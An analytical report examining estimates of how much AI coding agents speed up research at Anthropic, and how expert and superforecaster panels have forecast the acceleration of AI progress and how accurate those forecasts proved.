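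But someone sure that other work is the bottleneck could accept the low σ and conclude that much of the new code is useless. Some evidence from inside Anthropic supports that view. Richmond (2026), in *Anthropic Technical Expert*, reports that Fiona Fung, who manages the Claude Code team, said that "coding is no longer the bottleneck". If σ is 0.3 and AI makes coding 20 times as fast, Kwa's formulas imply that researchers should write only 4.4 times as much code, and any more would be waste. Their uplift would still be about 2.3, because they could use the time they saved for other work.

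### When AI helps less with important code

AI probably speeds up a throwaway plotting script more than the code that controls a large training run. Kwa therefore splits code into low-stakes and high-stakes code, and assumes the speedup for high-stakes code is the cube root of that for low-stakes code. If researchers used to split their coding time evenly between the two, AI would have to make low-stakes code 22.6 times as fast and high-stakes code 2.8 times as fast to produce the eightfold increase, and the uplift would be 2.49.

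Kwa considers it plausible that low-stakes code took up 30% to 90% of coding time before AI, which gives estimates of 2.33 to 2.66. His weights for the two kinds of code don't quite fit his assumption that researchers were already dividing their time as well as possible. With consistent weights, the same inputs give about 2.4 to 2.8, so his conclusion still holds. But the cube root is a guess, and a smaller speedup for high-stakes code would lower the estimate.

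### Longer code for the same result

All of these estimates assume that a line of code is worth as much as it was before AI. If AI uses more lines to do the same job, output has grown by less than a factor of eight.

METR's first trial provides some evidence that AI makes code longer. Ten of its developers completed tasks both with and without AI, and they added about 1.83 times as many lines when they could use it (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 2.57). If Anthropic's code has become longer by the same factor, its real output has grown by a factor of 4.4. The simple estimate then falls from 2.83 to 2.09, and Kwa's version with two kinds of code gives 1.84 to 2.08.

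Kwa calls the 1.83 figure "sketchy" because it comes from a few people using early-2025 models. He also doubts that longer code explains much of the recent growth, because AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code when output was 2.5 times the old level. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimates that AI's share of merged code was closer to 50% in late 2025, but Kwa's argument mostly holds even then. If AI's share of merged lines rose from 50% to 80% and its code is 1.83 times as long as a person's, longer code would explain only about a 1.2-fold increase, while total output grew 3.2-fold.

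This calculation assumes that AI's code has not become longer. It may have, because people who produce more code have less time to read it and notice what they could cut.

### Code that adds little to research

People also use AI to write code they would never have written by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include building a tool for visualising how a project's tasks depend on one another, and redoing all of a project's statistics for a single sanity check. Aigazine reports that, in a 2025 study of Anthropic's staff, 27% of the work done with Claude would not have happened otherwise.

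The production function already allows for some low-value code, since each extra piece of code adds less than the one before. The estimate is too high only if researchers write more low-value code than the function predicts.

If researchers use their time sensibly, such code must also have some minimum value. Suppose a researcher spends one hour using AI to write code that would take 25 hours by hand. For that hour to be well spent, the code must be worth at least as much as one hour of the researcher's ordinary work, or 4% of the value of 25 such hours. This minimum is too low to rule out much.

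Some of the new code is useful for research. According to Brinsa, one Anthropic researcher said that colleagues used to skip some experiments because the coding alone would have taken a day or two, and that with AI they test many more ideas. Other code helps the company's customers but probably does little for research. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one kind of error in Anthropic's service for outside developers a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same.

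Nate Rush, one of Kwa's colleagues at METR, thinks these problems could invalidate the argument. He calculates that if AI's code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be and about half of it has very little value, useful output has grown by a factor of only about 2.5. The simple formula then gives an uplift of 1.58. Rush agrees that an uplift of 2 is plausible, but thinks Kwa has put too much weight on a single metric.

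The eightfold figure is also an average across everyone who merged code in the previous twelve months. Suppose two researchers used to write equal amounts of code, and one now writes 15 times as much while the other writes the same as before. Their average output has grown eightfold, but their uplifts are 3.87 and 1, which average 2.44. Anthropic hasn't published enough for outsiders to tell how uneven the increase is.

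### When coding is more fun than other work

Kwa assumes that researchers spend their time where it helps research most. They might instead code more because working with agents is enjoyable, or because it feels productive.

Suppose σ is 1, so that a researcher would do best to keep coding for 20 hours a week. AI makes her 5.33 times as fast at coding, and she enjoys it so much that she codes for 30 hours. She now writes eight times as much code but spends half as much time on everything else. Her true uplift is the square root of 8 × ½, or 2. The simple formula would still give 2.83, because it doesn't account for the drop in her other work. If she had kept to 20 hours of coding, she would have written less code but achieved a higher uplift of 2.31.

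This worry is reasonable because developers in METR's first trial chose to use AI even though it slowed them down. Kwa replies that inexperience with the tools partly explains that result, and Anthropic's staff have had plenty of practice. But he accepts that people may now code more than they should, and expects the problem to grow as AI gets faster.

### The guessed share of coding time

The estimate depends much more on the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI than on σ. Kwa's figure of one half is roughly the median of what people told him they found reasonable. This table varies the share, using the simple formula and three views of how much useful code has grown:

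| Share of time spent coding before AI | All the code counts (8×) | Adjusted for length (4.4×) | Rush's estimate (2.5×) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.68 | 1.45 | 1.26 |
| 33% | 2.00 | 1.64 | 1.36 |
| 40% | 2.30 | 1.80 | 1.44 |
| 50% | 2.83 | 2.09 | 1.58 |
| 60% | 3.48 | 2.42 | 1.73 |
| 75% | 4.76 | 3.02 | 1.99 |

If every line counts in full, uplift exceeds 2 as long as researchers spent more than a third of their time coding. The required share rises to 47% after the adjustment for length, and to about 76% with Rush's estimate. That last share seems too high for people who also plan experiments, analyse results and go to meetings.

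It is believable that contributors spent about half their time coding. All eight researchers in Owen's 2024 interviews said that coding and debugging took a lot of time, and Anthropic's contributors include engineers, who presumably coded more than researchers did. But without records of how these people spent their time, 40% and 60% are about as easy to defend as 50%. Kwa's central estimate of about 2.5 is reasonable if half is right and most of the new code is useful. Moderately pessimistic assumptions would be enough to lower the estimated uplift from coding agents alone to between 1.5 and 2.

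### Replacing a question about productivity

Kwa's method replaces a direct question about productivity with a count of code output and an estimate of the share of time Anthropic's staff spent coding in 2024. Staff are better placed to make that estimate than to answer the direct question, which required them to imagine working without AI to arrive at a figure of 4x. They only have to remember how they spent their time, and they can check their memory against old calendars and code records.

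Mistakes about the share also have a limited effect on the simple estimate, which would change by about a fifth if the true share was 40% or 60% instead of 50%. By comparison, the developers in METR's first trial overestimated their own speed with AI by about half. Direct estimates at Anthropic have since become harder to interpret. Brinsa reports that by October 2026, staff in informal polls said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work.

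The method's estimate depends on what the company counts. Early in 2026, Anthropic's *Understand Claude Code’s impact with contribution metrics* reported a 67% increase in pull requests merged per engineer per day. Putting that figure into the simple formula gives an uplift of 1.29, while the 2.5-fold increase in lines of code at the end of 2025 gives 1.58. Neither unit reliably measures useful work, since a single pull request, for example, can contain ten lines or ten thousand.

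Estimated effort may be a better unit of output. When Epoch AI had three AI models estimate the hours behind OpenAI's Codex software, it told them to consider each change's difficulty as well as its size. The models ranked the pull requests in nearly the same order but disagreed about the hours, with the highest estimate typically 2.5 times the lowest. This disagreement matters less for Kwa's purpose because his formula needs only the growth in output between two periods, and a model that always estimated twice the true hours would still give the right growth. Low-value code would remain a problem, because a useless feature can take a lot of effort to write.

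Between late 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, the simple estimate of uplift rose from 1.58 to 2.83, a factor of 1.8. METR found the same factor when it compared Claude Fable 5 with Opus 4.6 in its November 2026 pilot. This match supports the estimate, but only weakly, because the pilot covered only one task, which suits AI well, and Fable 5 came out near the end of the second quarter.

### Later figures

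Anthropic's code output has grown much faster since Kwa's analysis. Willison (2026), in *Redesigning source control at Anthropic*, quotes the company as saying it merged about 2,500 code changes a day in May 2026 and more than 30,000 a day as of September. The accompanying chart shows about 17,000 a day in early September and a peak of 30,401 on 9 September.

These are counts of changes across the whole company, not lines per person, so they can't simply replace the eightfold figure. Anthropic also moved to a new code review system between late May and mid-July, which may have affected how much code goes into each change.

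Still, suppose the amount of code per person had also grown twelvefold after May. It would be 96 times the old level, and the simple formula would give an uplift of 9.8. Even allowing for limits such as computing power, that is hard to reconcile with METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models only about twice as fast as before. More likely, the changes have become smaller or less valuable on average. At that level of output, the uplift estimate would also depend heavily on σ, as the hypothetical row in the earlier table shows. Code output was therefore probably a better guide to researcher uplift in early 2026 than it is now.

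### Data that would settle the doubts

Anthropic could resolve much of the disagreement with records it already has or could easily collect:

- **How researchers divide their time, now and before AI.** Past records would replace the guess of one half. Current ones would help to pin down σ. If the coding share has stayed the same, σ is close to 1, and if it has fallen from 50% to about 17%, σ is close to 0.5.
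- **How much longer AI's code is.** The company could have an AI model remove every unnecessary line from samples of human and AI code, then compare how much each sample shrinks.
- **How much of the new code people use.** A tool that nobody has opened for three months probably added little.
- **Who writes the code, and what it is for.** Separate figures for research, products and infrastructure would show whether the increase is in work that improves models. Figures for the median contributor would show whether a few people account for most of it.

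The count should also include code that researchers never merge. Redwood estimated that AI wrote closer to 90% than 50% of Anthropic's code in late 2025, counting one-off scripts and other useful code. Much experimental code is never merged, so merged code may be a poor sample of what researchers write.

METR reviewed internal data on headcount and AI usage during its investigation of Anthropic in autumn 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). But Anthropic withheld some of the evidence from the public, including key intermediate measures and details of bottlenecks, and said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. That is a weaker reason for withholding time shares or the average length of a function, which would reveal little about how the company trains its models.

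## Forecasting panels on the acceleration of AI progress

Code records and staff surveys describe how much AI already helps research. To predict how much it will help, researchers often use forecasting panels, in which each member estimates the probability of the same future event.

### From opinions to probabilities

A panel needs questions that later events can settle, so a good question specifies a measure, a threshold and a date. "Will AI progress speed up dramatically?" is a poor question because two people could agree about everything that happened and still disagree about the answer. Panelists each give a probability, usually with written reasons, and the organisers report the median. The reasons matter because the median doesn't show how much panelists disagree. It can be 20% when everyone says 20%, and also when answers run from 1% to 90%.

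Conditional questions ask panelists for a forecast that assumes some other event happens first. Suppose a panelist gives a 10% chance that AI progress will triple in speed by a certain date, but 40% if AI first outperforms human researchers on long projects. Seeing that result would raise her forecast, so it may be worth building a test for it. If her answer stays near 10%, she may think the result is irrelevant, or she may already expect it. If she is already 95% sure of the result, assuming it can't raise her forecast above 10.5% (10% divided by 0.95).

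Alexander (2026) explains in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that a conditional forecast doesn't show what causes what. If AI can do long research projects by 2027, companies will probably also have spent heavily on chips, and that spending could speed up progress by itself. A company can use the forecast to interpret a test result, but not to estimate how much progress would slow if it stopped using AI for research.

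### The pilot on a threefold acceleration

In August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot with eight experts and ten superforecasters. The main question was how likely it is that effective compute will grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024.

The pilot defines growth in effective compute between an older model and a newer one as how many times more compute a team would have needed to match the newer model using algorithms from the older model's time. The team is assumed to have about three months to adapt those algorithms to the larger scale.

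Effective compute grows exponentially, so tripling the pace is a drastic change. If it had grown tenfold a year from 2018 to 2024, it would have grown a millionfold in total. At triple the pace, the same growth would take two years, or a thousandfold a year.

The deadline also makes the question's condition hard to meet. The two years must end before 2029, so they must begin by the start of 2027. If progress in 2027 continued at the old pace, progress in 2028 would have to be five times as fast. A panelist who expected AI to take over research during 2028 could therefore reasonably have given a low answer.

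The median answers were:

| What participants assumed | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 8% |
| AI outperforms people on open-ended, month-long research projects | 20.5% | 18% |
| AI outperforms people on day-long research tasks | Little change | Little change |
| A panel of experts agrees that AI can replace human researchers | Above 50% | Some much more sceptical |

Both groups thought the growth of physical compute was unlikely to accelerate sharply. They thought rapid acceleration was most likely to come from improvements in post-training, the training that follows a model's initial training on text.

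METR concludes that seeing whether AI can compete with people on month-long projects would resolve most of the disagreement about acceleration. The gap between the experts' and superforecasters' medians does shrink from 12 percentage points to 2.5, but almost entirely because the superforecasters changed their forecasts. The experts may already have expected AI to reach that level, or thought that something else would limit progress. Even if AI did outperform people on such projects, the median probability of a threefold acceleration would be only about one in five in both groups.

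The day-long tasks came from RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering. Participants considered a score of 1.4, roughly the average of the best human scores. Many already expected AI to reach it by 2027, so assuming this gave them little new information. One participant thought developers would end up training models for the test, perhaps unintentionally, without giving them broader skills. Another doubted that RE-Bench captured novelty and open-ended planning, and cited Owen's interviews with researchers as evidence that these matter. That doubt looks well founded, since agents in 2026 did well on problems with a clear score but failed when left alone with open-ended questions.

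The experts changed their forecasts far more when they assumed an expert consensus than when they assumed that AI would succeed on month-long projects. They evidently thought that AI would have to do much more than outperform researchers on a project to replace them. The superforecasters who remained sceptical may have distrusted expert opinion, or expected computing power to limit progress even if AI replaced human researchers.

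The two groups disagreed much more about the consequences. They estimated the probabilities of four extreme events, including a halving or doubling of global energy use in one year. The experts' medians were all above 18%, while the superforecasters' were all below 0.5%. The gap remained even when they assumed a tenfold acceleration. Experts generally took a threefold acceleration to imply artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. Superforecasters were split on this, and many expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent such extreme events.

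### How much weight the pilot can bear

With eight experts, the median is the midpoint between the fourth and fifth highest answers. If those were 10% and 30%, the median would be 20%, but it would rise to 30% if the person who said 10% had said 30% instead. METR warns that this makes some of the medians fragile, because participants disagreed by several orders of magnitude on several questions.

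The experts were also an unusual group. METR and the institute invited them for either technical research experience or experience in forecasting AI. One had a doctorate in computer science, another had a master's degree in a relevant subject, and three others had done machine-learning research. Their views on extreme events seem atypical. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports far lower figures from experts on its much larger panel, who gave a 0.3% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2030 and 2% by 2050. The two panels considered different events, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

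The question can be interpreted in different ways. No single benchmark can compare models of very different ability, so the pilot relies on an imaginary panel of experts to judge when two models are equally valuable. METR found signs that some participants had understood the concepts differently. METR also informally describes the target as fitting the three years of progress that ended with GPT-5 into each year. The formal question instead uses progress from 2018 to 2024, which makes the target lower if progress has been faster since then.

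Effective compute also grows when companies buy more chips, so a threefold acceleration would not show that AI had caused it. It also would not show that the acceleration could sustain itself, which in the growth models depends on a threshold.

The question is still open, but "yes" looks more likely than it did in August 2025. In November 2026, METR estimated a roughly twofold acceleration at Anthropic, though Lorica reports that the figure falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The estimate surprised even forecasters who expected fast progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project responded by forecasting that, without a deliberate slowdown, a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. At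 that point, a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI. Before the update, the most bullish of the group had put the chance of reaching that point before 2029 at 50%.

METR's estimate covers one company's progress on well-defined tasks, so it can't settle a question about effective compute. Progress would also have to speed up further to average three times the old pace over two full years, as the question requires.

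### A larger panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) began in June 2025 and plans to survey the same people every month for three years. Each survey is called a wave. At launch, the panel consisted of:

| Group | Members |
|---|---|
| AI policy specialists | 119 |
| Computer scientists | 76 |
| People in the AI industry | 76 |
| Economists | 68 |
| Superforecasters | 60 |
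| Members of the US public | About 1,400 |

Only 20 of the industry members worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. They made up about 6% of the experts, so they could hold very different views from the rest without changing the panel's median much.

If a survey recruits new people each time, its median can change simply because different people answered. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that surveying the same panel again may help separate real changes of mind from this noise.

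In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

### Wave 4: AI research and development

LEAP devoted its fourth wave, in November and December 2025, to the idea that AI could speed up its own development. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives these median expert forecasts for some indirect signs of it:

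| Measure | Starting point | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Best AI score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems | Not given | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 |
| Value of top AI companies per employee | $14.2 million in 2025 | $20 million by the end of 2030 |
| Share of new hires at 15 top technology companies with at most a year's experience | 7% | Close to 7% through 2040 |
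| Worldwide capacity of very large data centres | 36 gigawatts in 2024 | 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030 |

The panel's forecast amounts to growth of about 7% a year in the top companies' value per employee. That value might rise many times over if AI did most of the work, so the forecast doesn't suggest that the industry is about to replace its researchers with AI. But value per employee is a loose measure of automation, because a company that automates its research might hire more people elsewhere, and a stock-market bubble would raise its value without any automation. Panelists with similar forecasts often had different reasons. Some saw high valuations and the rush to build data centres as a bubble, while others expected AI agents to bring in much more revenue without more staff.

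### Wave 8: timelines and time horizons

In April and May 2026, LEAP asked about METR's time horizon, which measures the length of the software tasks that AI can complete. A model with an 80% time horizon of two hours succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a human expert two hours. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the median forecasts:

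| | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record at the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year the record reaches 8 hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

The experts' two answers imply a sharp slowdown. They expected the record to rise by a factor of 2.3 in the last eight months of 2026, then take at least three more years to rise by a factor of 2.4. Some may have expected this for a reason, such as a shortage of computing power. But people also tend to give round, distant dates for long-term questions without checking them against their short-term forecasts. The superforecasters' answers imply a much milder slowdown.

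LEAP also asked about AGI, which it defined as a commercially available system that outperforms 90% of professionals at almost all the non-physical tasks in their jobs, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Because these dates are conditional on agreement before 2100, combining the experts' two answers gives only about a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%).

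The panel's expectations for AI rose somewhat over nine months. On a ten-point scale of how much AI will matter by 2040, where 8 is comparable to electricity, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These averages cover only people who answered both times, so changes in membership don't explain the increase.

### Economists, computer scientists and superforecasters

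In LEAP's first three waves, computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists made very similar forecasts. Of the institute's 408 pairwise comparisons between groups, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, while chance alone would produce about 20. This is evidence against the popular idea that economists are sceptical about AI and people in the industry are enthusiastic. It doesn't rule out the divide between frontier companies and universities that Field and colleagues found, because most of LEAP's industry members didn't work at frontier companies.

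Asking both professions for the same final number therefore seems to add little. In METR's first trial, too, economists and machine-learning experts made almost the same wrong forecast. Each profession may contribute more by answering questions about what it knows best, such as how researchers spend their hours or how easily labour can replace computing power.

In the first three waves, superforecasters predicted less progress than experts in 26% of forecasts and more in 4%, with no significant difference in the rest. But in Wave 8, they expected both the eight-hour time horizon and AGI sooner than the experts did.

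### What has happened since

Several of the panel's forecasts were soon out of date:

- **Programming.** Shortly after Wave 4 closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), the score that the median expert had forecast for the end of 2030. Todd (2026), a LEAP panelist, puts the best score by the end of 2025 at 53% in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.
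- **Mathematics.** The median expert in 2025 gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, that its AI agents had found.
- **Time horizon.** METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos Preview on 8 May 2026, before Wave 8 had even closed. That was already within the range of the medians for the end of the year.
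- **Revenue.** Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026. It reached $100 billion by July.

The programming forecast missed by only about three problems. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the test had just 15, so the 33% score meant five correct answers and the 14% forecast meant about two.

Checking forecasts early also makes panels seem to underestimate AI progress more than they do. A record score can only rise, so a forecast for 2030 can be shown to be too low in 2026, but not too high until 2030. This can't explain why the misses were so large, or why some forecasts for the end of 2025 were also too low. Panelists mostly expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by then, but the figure was 5.7%. Forecasters did better on the wider economy, since most correctly expected no large effects on GDP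 or employment by now.

People who forecast well in other fields still seem to underestimate AI progress. Todd finds that superforecasters underestimated recent progress more than AI experts did, although the two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 near-term questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. AI forecasters have had the same problem, even though Alexander reports that they now match or beat the best people on ordinary questions. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year.

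Future forecasts may also be harder to check. Kinniment and colleagues warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure, and a panel can't score its forecasts without reliable measurements.

### When a vote share is not a probability

In one of its first questions, LEAP described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030 and asked its experts what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each one in 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI does years of research in days or weeks and outperforms any human software engineer. The average expert's answer for this scenario was 23%. The institute originally reported that figure as the chance that the scenario would best match reality, and corrected the report in November 2025 after readers noticed the mistake.

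Suppose Ana thinks there is a 10% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, she expects 90% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario, and if it doesn't, she expects 10% to choose it. On average, she expects 18% (0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 10%). Ben is certain that progress won't be rapid, but he also expects 18% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. Both can answer 18%, although only Ana thinks rapid progress is possible.

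Ana's best answer also depends on how the institute scores her. It is 18% because LEAP penalises the square of each error. If LEAP penalised the size of the error instead, her best answer would be 10%, the share she considers most likely. Few people would work this out during a long survey. The question ran to more than three pages, and one superforecaster later said he had misread it. Correcting the report therefore didn't fully solve the problem, because nobody knows how many people answered the question the institute meant to ask.

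The institute had a sensible reason for asking about other panelists. A vote produces a definite result for scoring forecasts, even if people never agree on how fast progress was. A panel could avoid the confusion by asking each member two separate questions: how likely rapid progress is, and how likely it is that most panelists will later say it happened. Nobody can score the first answer, but it shows what the member believes.

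In Wave 8, panelists estimated the probability that more than half of them would agree that AGI exists. Their answers are real probabilities, but they mix beliefs about AI with beliefs about the panel. Someone who expects AGI in 2040 might answer 2045 because they think their colleagues will be slow to accept it. The pilot's question about a threefold acceleration has a similar weakness, because the answer depends on how a panel of experts would compare the models.

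## How accurate insiders' forecasts have been, and why they err

Most forecasts from current panels are too recent to score. A 2022 tournament, surveys going back to 2016 and a few predictions by company leaders that gave specific dates offer a longer record. Experts outside the companies have mostly underestimated progress in AI, while the best-known prediction from inside a company was an overestimate.

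### A forecasting tournament from 2022

Over four months in 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers encouraged them to forecast accurately and to give reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. Both groups were far more accurate than educated members of the public.

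On AI, both groups expected too little. The table shows the probabilities they had given to results that AI went on to achieve:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
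| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These are not four independent mistakes. Language models improved faster than almost anyone expected, and that one surprise probably explains most of the misses.

The experts were more accurate than superforecasters on AI but less accurate on climate technology, where they also expected more progress. Their median forecast was that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024. Superforecasters predicted $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Specialists may simply tend to expect fast progress in their own field, which happened to be right for AI.

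### Surveys of published researchers

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences four times since 2016. The 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report that the expected date of human-level AI depended heavily on the wording of the question:

| What AI Impacts asked | Year with a 50% chance |
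|---|---|
| In how many years will there be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people? | 2040 |
| How likely is it that machines will be able to do so in 10, 20 and 40 years? | 2057 |
| Both versions combined | 2047 |
| Both versions combined, but about every occupation instead of every task | 2116 |

The last two dates are 69 years apart, but they should be close together, because machines that can do every task better and more cheaply should also be able to do every job. People asked about occupations had to consider specific jobs first, which may have made them more cautious. They may also have thought about when employers would adopt the technology, although the instructions were to consider only what was feasible. AI Impacts doesn't know which explanation is right, or which wording gives more accurate forecasts.

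Respondents were also asked about their own job, AI researcher. In the journal version of the paper, Grace and colleagues show that the expected date for automating it was later than the dates for truck drivers, shop assistants and surgeons, and later than the date that other respondents, chosen at random, gave for automating every human task. Respondents skipped the question about AI researchers more often than any other, though 90% of those who saw it answered. When AI Impacts asked which occupation would be among the last to be automated, the most common answers were jobs in computing and mathematics.

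Some of the 2023 forecasts already look far too slow. Respondents thought it would take 27 years for AI to have an even chance of being able to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, without human help. OpenAI's agents solved one in less than three years. Respondents also expected it to take 19 years for AI to be able to turn a one-sentence research question into a machine-learning paper good enough for a leading conference. Whether that forecast was too slow is still debatable, since the agents left alone with two such questions in mid-2026 produced papers that deserved rejection.

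Researchers' forecasts have moved both later and earlier. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that 352 researchers surveyed in 2016 put the automation of all jobs 122 years away. The 2022 survey gave an even later date, and the forecasts for 15 of the 18 tasks that could be compared with 2016 had also moved later. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date by which AI was expected to be able to do every human task moved 13 years closer. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which covers the 2024 survey, sums up the newer answers as "sooner than we thought".

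A reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) objected that only 15% of those invited had responded, and that people unconcerned about AI might have ignored the invitation. AI Impacts found little sign of this. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when human-level AI would arrive, so the survey did not mainly attract enthusiasts. But people in industry were less likely to respond than academics. The surveys therefore record what the wider field believed, and only a small share of the responses came from insiders.

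### Two predictions from company leaders

In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and "may" be writing essentially all of it within twelve months. A photo caption in Fore's *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming* (2025) changed "may" to "will", so his original words are a better basis for scoring the prediction.

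Amodei didn't specify whose code he meant. ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* says that the prediction had not come true for the software industry as a whole after six months, and that the true share would be extremely hard to measure. Redwood Research interpreted the prediction more generously, considering only Anthropic's own code.

Even then, Amodei missed the deadline. Seven months after the prediction, he called it "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then said it applied to "many teams" but "not uniformly". Redwood thought AI was writing about half of the company's merged code. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, put the share across the company at "pretty much 100%". Yet Anthropic's published figure for May 2026, fourteen months after the prediction, was "more than 80%".

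Amodei was right about the direction but wrong about the speed. The technology blog Daring Fireball saved his prediction for a year, expecting to laugh at it, but concluded in *Claim Chowder* (2026) that AI might well be writing 90% of new code by then. Redwood interprets "three to six months" as roughly a 65% chance of success within six months. That leaves about a one-in-three chance of a miss, so a single miss is weak evidence of poor judgment. Redwood was more troubled that Amodei had declared success early, because people inside a company should at least be reliable about the present.

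OpenAI did better with its own target. In October 2025, chief executive Sam Altman called it "plausible" that the company would have an "intern-level" AI research assistant by September 2026, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026). OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had one.

OpenAI deserves some credit for this forecast. *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) described the target in March much as OpenAI defined it six months later, so OpenAI doesn't seem to have made the target easier at the last minute. But the forecast was only that success was "plausible", so a miss would not have contradicted it. OpenAI also judged for itself whether it had met the target, and agents still needed human help with many of the tasks they completed.

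A target is also easier to hit than a forecast of something outside the forecaster's control, because OpenAI could assign more researchers and chips to building the intern if it fell behind. Meeting the target shows that OpenAI can judge what it can build in a year, which is useful, but doesn't show that it can predict how much the intern will speed up its research.

### Forecasts that are still open

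The next forecast to reach its deadline is Anthropic's. In late 2025, Redwood noted that the company expected "powerful AI" by early 2027, and worried that Anthropic would be slow to admit it if the forecast proved wrong.

OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The company describes this as a system that works "under human supervision". Under that description, OpenAI could declare success with a system that needs a person to check its work every day, or wait for one that can run a whole project. Outsiders could score the target fairly only if OpenAI said in advance which projects the system should complete and how much help it may have.

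Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has put the chance of automated AI research by the end of 2028 at 60%. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation and about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

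Clark's and Erdil's forecasts are closer than the dates 2028 and 2040 make them sound. Clark put the chance of his event happening by the end of 2028 at 60%, and Erdil put the chance of his at 20%. Suppose a forecaster treats the two events as the same and finds both men equally credible. She should consider Clark's view three times as likely to be right as Erdil's if the event happens by then, and Erdil's twice as likely as Clark's if it doesn't, since Erdil gave that outcome 80% and Clark gave it 40%. Either result would be informative, but neither would settle who was right. The real disagreement is probably smaller still, because Erdil's event is harder to achieve.

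Erdil's own forecast seems to have changed. In an earlier interview with Patel, about two years after ChatGPT's release, he expected full automation of remote work to take around another 30 years.

### Why insiders might be wrong

Insiders' forecasts may be earlier than academics' partly because believers in rapid progress are more likely to join the companies.

The evidence for this is mostly what researchers say about one another. Grace and colleagues checked whether respondents' backgrounds predicted when they expected human-level AI. Respondents who had studied in Asia gave earlier dates, but there was no such difference between those in industry and those in academia. This is evidence against a general industry bias, but not necessarily against a bias at a few frontier companies.

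A belief that leads someone to join a frontier AI company can still be true. Someone who joined in 2020 because they expected language models to improve quickly turned out to be right. A fair test would compare the accuracy of forecasts people made before joining with that of forecasts by colleagues who stayed in universities.

Money is the most common explanation. Companies raise funds by promising rapid progress, and employees who own shares benefit if investors believe the promise. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes *The Economist*'s suspicion that people make some of the grandest claims about AI "with at least one eye on marketing". Redwood points out that Amodei's premature claim of success fits this explanation.

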